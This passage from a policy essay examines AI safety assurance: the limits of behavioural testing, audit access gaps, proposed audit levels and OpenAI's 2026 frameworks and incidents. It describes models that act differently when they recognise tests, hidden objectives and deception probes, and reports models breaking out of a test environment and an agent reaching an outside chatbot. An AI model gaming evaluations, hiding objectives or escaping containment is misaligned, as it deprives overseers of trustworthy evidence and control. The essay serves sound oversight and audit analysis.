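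Thirty million tests is only three days' worth of ordinary use, so a large developer could probably run them, though it would need a reliable way to judge the answers. A bigger problem is that the arithmetic treats the tests as a random sample of real use, but users do things that no tester thought to include. Even a random sample can miss rare triggers. If one in a million real uses includes a request that sets off dangerous behavior, this will happen about ten times a day, but a random sample of 10,000 uses would have only a 1% chance of including such a request.

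Another problem is that models increasingly distinguish evaluations from real use, according to Seth and Sankarapu (2026) in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would, but the test can't show whether it does.

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the models appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to give AI company employees more cautious answers, after longer and more critical reasoning. The differences were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the change in behavior harder to spot.

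Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling random conversations is enough, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

Passing thousands of tests can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose we run 10,000 tests on a model that we think has a 5% chance of having a dangerous tendency. If it does, it recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in them, and it misbehaves once in every 2,000 uses that it takes to be real. It would mistake about 100 of the tests for real use, so it would have about a 95% chance of passing them all. Passing would lower our estimate only from 5% to about 4.8%. Yet if the model took all of its 10 million daily uses to be real, it would misbehave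 5,000 times a day. As with the weekly siren test that never reached the gas detector, the clean result would give people confidence with very little reason.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments are asking for claims that behavioral tests can't support, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A claim that rests on a test only the developer can run is fragile for the first reason, and "this model never deceives anyone", backed by 10,000 tests that found no deception, is fragile for the second.

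They accept that behavioral tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as that a model treats different groups alike or resists certain kinds of attack, but they object to using them to show that a dangerous property is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access outside checkers can get. They rank access on a five-step scale. At the bottom, a checker can only send the model questions and read its answers. Higher steps add the developer's documents, then a view of the model's internal activity, then its weights and training data. At the top, a government uses its legal powers to get access. The audit gap differs from the audit expectation gap in accounting, which depends on what the public expects.

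They applied the idea to 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks from around the world. Green meant that independent checkers could routinely verify the claims, amber meant that they could do so partly or with special access, and red meant that they would need access nobody currently gives them at scale. No instrument was fully green. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests with a questionnaire, came closest because tests can settle most of its claims. The systemic-risk rules in the EU's AI Act were amber, and California's SB 53 was red.

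These ratings depend heavily on judgment. Seth and Sankarapu checked only 4 of the 21 instruments against the legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledge that deciding what access checkers should have is partly a value judgment. When they tested the result by changing the five most debatable amber ratings to green for the simpler claims, 17 of the 21 instruments still had a gap for at least one kind of claim.

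Changing a few colors doesn't test the paper's method for assigning them, which has its own problems. The table lists the same kind of access for SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules, but rates SB 53 red and the EU rules amber. The paper rates SB 53 red because nobody can rule out hidden objectives from a model's answers and a company's documents, which is equally true in Europe. It also says that legislators dropped civil penalties from SB 53, but the act allows up to $1 million per violation, and this is one of the four rows that were checked against the law.

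Under SB 53, too, a developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and summarize the results, but it doesn't have to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu read the stronger claim into the law because they think the summary would mean little without it. They concede that many of these rules deliberately require an accountable process instead of proof, which explains part of the gap. The count of colors is therefore weak evidence that regulators have misunderstood anything. The argument about tests doesn't depend on the count, because a model that hides a property and a model that lacks it can produce the same answers.

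### Auditing the company

Outsiders who can't establish what a model will do can at least examine the people and systems that control it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

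They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer may run an internal model with far more freedom than the product the auditors tested, or relax a filter the day after the auditors leave. Two components may each be safe alone but dangerous together, as the Nimrod's hot duct and fuel system were. If a company protects its public product well but its stored weights badly, a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Auditors would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and its uses, and who makes decisions and under what pressures.

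#### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous one.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, its written reasoning, some internal documents and key staff | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
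| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
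| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware, facilities at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year with some investment, and thought the third and fourth might be ready in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

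At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they start to check for themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests and comparing what staff say about a release with the records. They would also confirm that the model they tested is the one the public is using.

The levels measure how sure auditors can be that the company has told them the truth more than how well anyone understands the model. Even at the third level, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available training methods among the remaining uncertainties. Even if a company were completely honest and its auditors could see everything, both could be wrong about what the model would do in an untested situation.

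#### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. They propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the public product continuously.

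Each finding would also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of them changed significantly, the finding would lapse until someone reviewed it. But nobody agrees on what counts as a significant change to an AI model. If every small update counts, the auditors will never finish, and if few updates do, the company can make a risky change without triggering a review.

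Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that could do these audits, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They therefore have a stake in demand for audits as well as experience of what goes wrong. The paper classes METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first level 1 audits.

### Checking developers against their own frameworks

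*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) made an earlier, narrower proposal, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its published framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, but outsiders usually couldn't tell whether the companies were following them. Two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

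Homewood and colleagues distinguish whether a company complies with its safety framework from whether the framework is adequate, meaning that it would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it perfectly. A compliance review can detect policy-practice decoupling, but a company with an inadequate framework could still pass every year.

They sketch three versions of a review. In the lightest, one of the big four accounting firms compares the company's organization charts and public documents with the framework, with no set completion date. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the firm found. This comes very close to a ritual of verification, since the public would learn only that somebody checked. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical specialists turn the framework into a detailed list of controls and test them every year against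 internal records, staff interviews and the company's systems. The company publishes a summary and postpones certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

Reviews also carry risks. Reviewers may leak or steal secrets. Homewood and colleagues mention a person who noticed a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to access customer data at Capital One, an American bank. Staff may censor themselves in front of outsiders, although some tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their own managers. A mistaken review could give people a false sense of security.

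#### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

The published reviews have mostly examined a developer's conclusions about risk rather than checking its promises one by one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to several METR reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, well beyond what level 1 requires.

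The team's first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much of such a review can stay hidden. It covers how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the existence of redactions and how much its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

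Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and by Seth and Sankarapu's definition the conclusions are fragile for everyone outside METR and Anthropic. They are still better supported than a statement from Anthropic alone. Readers also know that evidence is missing and can discount the conclusions accordingly, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had removed it silently.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says the evaluators will watch models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Their work includes the kind of compliance check that Homewood and colleagues described. Anthropic concedes that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic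 is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues had asked for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

Evaluators who work beside the staff learn things that aren't in the documents. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because getting a million documents is as useless to them as getting none. But Chiodo also worries that auditors who work in a company's offices and socialize with its staff will become their friends and find it hard to criticize them.

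Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract, and its auditors could start before it has written the standards they are supposed to check.

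### Does a good process make a safe model?

An audit of an AI developer is useful evidence about its models only if a good process tends to produce a safe model. Inferring safety from process in aviation depends on four conditions: someone has measured the link between the two, the new product resembles earlier ones, developers did what their records say, and the people who write the rules learn about failures. AI development currently clearly meets none of these conditions, though an audit can help with the third.

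Nobody has measured whether practices such as outside testing before release prevent disasters. Researchers would have to compare the number of disasters at developers that follow a practice with the number at developers that don't, which is impossible with about a dozen companies and no catastrophes. They could study smaller failures, such as how often a model helps with a crime when it should refuse, but a practice that reduces those may do nothing about a model that deceives its developer.

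Airliner designs changed slowly, but AI developers may change the training method, size and available tools of their major models within a year, partly to produce abilities that earlier models didn't have. A predecessor's good record is least useful for judging those new abilities.

Service history is harder to judge, because AI models are short-lived but very heavily used. At 10 million uses a day, a model handles about 1.8 billion in six months. Common failures show up quickly on that scale, and developers can fix them. But under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a model with a clean record would have only an even chance of getting through its next 1.8 billion uses without a failure, and by then the developer may have replaced it. Some failures also go unnoticed until after a model is off the market. If someone uses a model to help design a weapon, investigators might not find out for years,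 if ever. Rules requiring developers to report serious incidents are too new to have produced much of a record.

### What auditors can still find

These gaps limit what a clean audit shows, but they do not weaken evidence of problems that auditors can find without predicting the model's behavior. If a developer says it tested whether a model would help make biological weapons and an auditor finds that nobody ran the test, readers should stop relying on the claim, even though the model may be harmless. Auditors can also find that a promised filter was off for some customers, that staff left out the worst results, or that the model they examined differs from the one on sale.

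Sampling works well here too. If a framework contains 50 specific promises and the company has broken five, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one broken promise. The method fails if the framework makes few specific promises, because the reviewer has little definite to check.

A developer can also reduce how much it needs to prove by using control, an approach some AI researchers favor. The developer designs the surrounding system so that the model could do little damage even if it tried. British nuclear inspectors took a similar approach to safety-critical software. In an AI system, other software might inspect the model's actions, and a person might have to approve the risky ones. Auditors can attack these safeguards directly to see if they hold. Seth and Sankarapu consider control useful but reply that it limits the harm from a model without showing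 what the model is like.

#### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognize patterns in the model's internal activity, such as those that accompany deceptive answers. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe might still expose a model that behaves well because the situation looks like a test.

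An error rate of 1% is high when deception is rare. If 1 in 10,000 answers is deceptive, a million answers will include 100 deceptive ones. The probe will flag at least 95 of those, along with about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 100 will be deceptive. The probe can tell auditors where to look, but it doesn't prove that a model is honest. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind contest in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Since the teams differed in both data and tools, the contest doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

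One proposed trial would combine three kinds of evidence for a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A probe would detect whether the model recognizes such a request. Researchers would then alter parts of the model's internal activity to find out which parts produce the refusal, and compare the model before and after safety training to see if the pattern appeared during that training. An independent checker would repeat all three tests inside a sealed computing environment to keep the weights secret, and would publish the result even if the evidence didn't hold up. An independent body would set the minimum standard so that the developer and its checker couldn't agree on an easier one.

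Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that developers could train a model to produce the pattern the checker expects, much as offices learn to fill in forms for auditors. Using three kinds of evidence makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The sealed environments also currently work only for models with up to about 70 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Seth and Sankarapu think that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers for narrower claims instead of ones nobody can check.

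## 2026: What the theories predict for AI assurance documents

Critics said that Power found hollow audits because he went looking for them. To avoid the same mistake with AI developers' documents, it helps to write down what each theory predicts and what would count against it before examining the evidence.

| Prediction | Source | What to look for | What would refute it | Record to December 2026 |
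|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable items multiply and hard judgments go unrecorded | Power on auditability | More figures and dates, but no reasons for decisions such as when to stop testing | Developers regularly publish disputed judgments and their reasons | Supported for published documents |
| Stated practice and real practice part under release pressure | Meyer and Rowan | Releases that skip a required step | Developers keep accepting costly delays, even when rivals are ahead | Contradicted by OpenAI's costliest decisions in 2026 |
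| Stricter enforcement raises compliance faster than safety | Bromley and Powell, Wijen | Complete paperwork, but no matching fall in failures that outsiders measure | Failures fall as fast as compliance rises | Untested |
| Wording turns vague and defensive | Power on secondary risk, Hood | New versions drop promises that someone could prove broken | New versions contain more such promises | Supported for release rules, contradicted for daily controls |
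| Incidents lead to more documents | Power on audit failure | New documents after each failure | Failures that change the work but add no paperwork | Supported, but easily met |
| Reviewers chosen by developers reassure | Power on comfort, the Gujarat experiment | Favorable reviews that a randomly assigned reviewer contradicts | The two reviewers agree | Untested |

Most of the record comes from OpenAI, whose models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The signs therefore mostly describe one company in an unusual year. Signs are also easier to choose after the events than before them, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

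### Exact times, unmarked judgments

Some parts of developers' safety policies are easier to check than others. METR's (2025) review of what these policies have in common lists timetables for testing and an intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate what a model can do. An auditor can confirm from the dates of the tests that they followed the timetable, but has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

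OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model can't move to the next stage until a review has covered both the model and its safeguards. The fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor with access could time how long the system takes to stop a job's output.

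The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to give the order. On 20 September an agent in training used a badly configured internet service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The new system removes whatever part of that delay was technical. Jobs also now stop automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The response to other problems may still depend on how quickly someone decides that they are serious.

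In the Tech Policy Press article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues that regulators cannot see how developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Despite the AI Office's powers, developers still make these decisions, and nothing obliges them to present them as decisions.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The testers improve their methods every week, and the model completes 20 tasks after one week, 31 after two and 37 after three. If they stop there, the developer can truthfully report 37. A regulator who repeats the final test as a back-check will also get 37 and won't see the problem. To question the decision to stop, the regulator would have to know that the score was still rising.

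One of Martino Lena's real examples concerns GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that sometimes refuses dangerous tasks, leaving testers unsure whether it could have done them. Suppose it completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 37.5% if testers leave them out, and 50% if they count as successes. OpenAI took the cautious option of counting them as successes and disclosed this in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible, but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes the choice from a technical method.

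OpenAI also reported in the card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better science might measure such a loss more accurately, but it can't determine how much loss is acceptable.

Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers must make such choices. Developers would say what they chose at each point and why, but could still choose differently from one another. The Office could then see which company was the outlier. The list would miss any choice nobody has thought of, and Power would probably expect companies to settle on stock answers, such as "we stopped when results converged". But a stock answer is easier to challenge than silence, because the Office can ask for the weekly scores.

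So far the prediction holds in a weaker form. OpenAI published both of its judgments about Astra without marking them as judgments. Secrecy could also explain why public documents contain so few reasons, since a full account of how a company tests its models would help competitors. Evaluators who work inside a company could check its internal files for the missing arguments. Secrecy would be the better explanation if the arguments were there, and Power's if nobody had written them down.

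### The author of the safety reports resigns

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. He was not an engineer, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team's job as turning the work of technical staff into documents that outsiders could understand. Robinson is a rare witness because he wrote assurance documents and then publicly criticized the company they described.

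Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His essay praised his former colleagues but said the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushed from launch to launch (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

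OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's complaint fits means-ends decoupling better than it fits a broken promise. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI has openly defended the approach, so Robinson could be right even if an auditor found that the company does exactly what it says.

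The evidence of broken promises is better for earlier years. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team for controlling very advanced AI and pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed another safety team that October and a third in February 2026.

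Developers have also changed policies openly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course. The new policies match the new practice, so this isn't decoupling. The reversals suggest that a company under commercial or political pressure may rewrite a promise instead of quietly breaking it, in which case a reviewer who only checks compliance would find nothing wrong.

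However, OpenAI followed its safety policies several times in 2026 when doing so was expensive. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking skills, which requires stronger safeguards. The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because of the chatbot incident. Constantin reports that it shelved an Astra launch that week after the model failed the company's safety tests.

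OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's duties to its nonprofit parent, calls this limited evidence that the oversight is working.

Giving up a launch is good evidence that the policy is more than show. But most of these decisions came after a public scandal, while California's attorney general was investigating, so outside attention may explain them better than the policy does. The policy would face a harder test if OpenAI's model narrowly failed an evaluation when few outsiders were paying attention and a rival had just released a better model.

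### A separate framework for the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says that its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's legal framework covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it has deployed internally. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was being tested at the time, and OpenAI's November document treats research and internal deployment as separate stages. OpenAI may therefore have been able to comply fully with a framework that did not cover the model, although the exception for models that get around oversight might apply.

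Having two frameworks also affects what a regulator can enforce. If SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow only the newer one, the company could break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without violating that requirement, although the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

This shows that a company can prepare its paperwork quickly, but not that safety has lagged behind. Regulators had barely begun to enforce either set of rules by December, and no one publishes a regular measurement of safety to compare with compliance. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure because stricter enforcement should make companies report more of them. A better measure would be how well each company's safeguards hold up when the same outside team spends the same number of hours every few months trying to break them.

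Even then, compliance would probably rise before the outside team's results improved, because a company can write a framework in weeks, while better methods of controlling a model may take years. The prediction would gain support only if those results stayed flat or got worse long after the paperwork was complete.

### Two versions of one framework

OpenAI wrote the first Preparedness Framework, labeled "Beta", in December 2023 and published a second version in April 2025. The theory of secondary risk predicts that the second version contains fewer promises that someone could prove broken.

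| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A scorecard giving the risk level in each category | Reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards |
| Condition for release | A rating of "medium" or lower, after safeguards | For a highly capable model, risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Scope of testing | "any possible worst-case scenarios" | Defined thresholds in fewer categories |
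| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

The condition for release became harder to check because, under version 2, the company decides what is "sufficient", whereas under the Beta version a reader could compare a published rating with the decision to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company's leaders "can approve or reject" them and that the board's safety committee oversees the result. The clause about rivals is defensive too, since it gives the company a published reason to lower its standard.

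But some of the lost promises were not worth keeping. OpenAI could never have fulfilled its 2023 intention to test for any possible worst case, just as oil companies could never have collected spills as large as they promised to. The old rating was also less objective than it looked, because somebody at OpenAI had to decide that a model's risk was "medium". Version 2 defines its highest level of hacking skill clearly enough that OpenAI later had to admit one of its models had reached it.

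*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post the blogger thezvi wrote when the Beta version appeared, called the framework promising if OpenAI honored its requirements "in spirit" and did not treat them as boxes to tick. Comparing wording can't show whether OpenAI does this, because a company may follow the spirit of a vague rule or evade a precise one.

Documents from late 2026 offer mixed evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". That goal is not binding, and the guidelines set no date for reaching it. The November document, by contrast, describes exact controls that a court or an auditor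 could compare with the facts.

The simplest explanation is that companies are specific about what they have built and vague about what they haven't worked out, as an honest author would be. The theory of secondary risk doesn't fit the November document well, because liability should make a company cautious about both, and the document appeared while California was suing OpenAI.

One company's documents are a small sample. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each company had committed to do. Researchers could score every new version in the same way. If scores dropped mainly for promises with legal consequences, that would be strong evidence of defensive drafting.

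### From the July break-in to November's safety reviews

OpenAI published a series of documents after the July break-in, some of them prompted by further incidents:

- On 18 August it announced its training pause and new safety requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original Preparedness Framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.
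- On 26 August it published an investigation of the break-in, which it called a "warning shot". METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, wrote their own reports.
- On 28 September, while its most capable models were still on hold after the chatbot incident, it published the guidelines on safety cases.
- On 18 November it published its account of how it manages risk from training to release.

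Power's theory predicts this, but so does almost any theory, because the public wanted to know what had happened and a company that wrote nothing would have looked worse. Power's stronger claim is that new paperwork replaces awkward questions. The evidence here mostly contradicts that claim, because OpenAI also took its training offline, built the central stop system and added two independent layers of blocking after the September incident.

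日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also admitted it does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, which is why it isolates and monitors the models. Robinson asked whether a company should keep moving at this speed if it learns about its weaknesses by failing. The chatbot incident supports his concern, since it happened a month after the company announced its stricter requirements.

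Safety cases could become either a useful check or a ritual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases about whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI wants them for training, where they are harder to make because the model changes while people are judging it. An argument that was sound at the start of a run may not cover the abilities the model has acquired by the end, so OpenAI would have to say which changes would invalidate it.

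The same company would write the case and decide whether to accept it, so outsiders would learn little from its approval unless it sometimes refused. OpenAI has said no at least once, when it shelved the Astra launch. If it published how many reviews ended in a refusal or a delay, readers could begin to judge whether its approval is informative.

### Reviewers the developer chose

The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to distrust reviewers whom a company chooses and pays, and AI developers still largely decide who examines them. OpenAI uses outside testers for its most capable models. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and days later committed to having outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic made both decisions itself, though Lena allows that it may have made them in good faith.

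METR and Redwood's reports on the July break-in don't test the prediction. Everyone already knew that something had gone badly wrong, so the reviewers did not have to decide whether to reveal a problem the client had kept quiet. A better test would be a review that found a serious problem just before a launch, when publishing the finding would cost the developer money.

The Future of Life Institute graded the developers without being hired by them, and in July 2026 it failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The contrast with favorable paid reviews suggests that payment may influence the results, but the institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI and may be inclined to give low marks, just as a paid reviewer may be inclined to give high ones. The favorable reviews may also be correct.

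Separating these explanations would require sending two reviewers to the same developer, one chosen by the company and one by lottery, and comparing their findings. No one had done this by December. In September, OpenAI announced in a policy statement that it supported California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. Standards would help readers compare reviews, but they wouldn't by themselves change who picks the reviewer.

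### When published words start to bind

Other mechanisms could make assurance documents more truthful over time, and each gives a prediction of its own.

Liability for false statements should make companies check their claims before publishing them. It could also make them claim less, which is why vague wording is predicted. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law lets a company stay silent. The EU's Code calls for developers to justify the remaining risk, so their safest course is to answer truthfully, whereas SB 53 leaves them more room to say little. One sign that liability is working would be companies correcting their own reports before anyone complains. California's deception claim against OpenAI is an early test, but no court has ruled on it.

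Employees can also hold a company to its published words. OpenAI lets any employee propose that the company disclose an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so OpenAI's own leaders have the final say. Leike and Robinson criticized the company only as they left it. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has linked the dismissals to Robinson's resignation, but they could still make other employees more cautious. The prediction has some support because employees do speak up, but there is little evidence yet that the company has changed its behavior as a result.

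Employees can check a specific promise much more easily than a vague one. Leike's team could compare the computing power it received with the 20% that OpenAI had promised. Robinson's complaint about a lack of care is harder to settle because no document specifies how much care is enough.

The most hopeful prediction comes from Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), who studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks promise to consider the possible social and environmental harm from large projects they finance, such as dams and pipelines. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* argues that a commitment a bank adopts largely for show can become real. Once the bank has publicly described itself as responsible, activists and its own staff can demand that it live up to the description, and managers find it increasingly awkward to refuse. Decoupling may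 therefore be only temporary. The study covered one industry, so it shows how the change can happen but not how often.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may have developed in this way. The first version, written in 2023, included a "Critical" level that imposed no burden on the company because none of its models came close. Three years later, OpenAI gave Astra that rating for hacking skills and accepted the extra safeguards. The 2023 document also promised a Safety Advisory Group, which now settles disputes about which incidents to publish. But OpenAI may have been sincere about both from the beginning, in which case neither started as a ceremony. To show creeping commitment, researchers would need evidence that managers first treated the framework as a formality and later found that they couldn't ignore it.

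The framework's recent history also shows how a company could escape its commitments. OpenAI announced that the original was out of date in the same month it warned that Astra might reach the Critical level. There were good reasons to rewrite a document from 2023, and the new rules have so far been stricter. But a company can also rewrite a commitment just as it starts to limit what the company can do, and the public would then see a new document instead of a broken promise. Readers can check whether this is happening by comparing what each version requires of a model at the Critical level, beginning with the version OpenAI applied to Astra.
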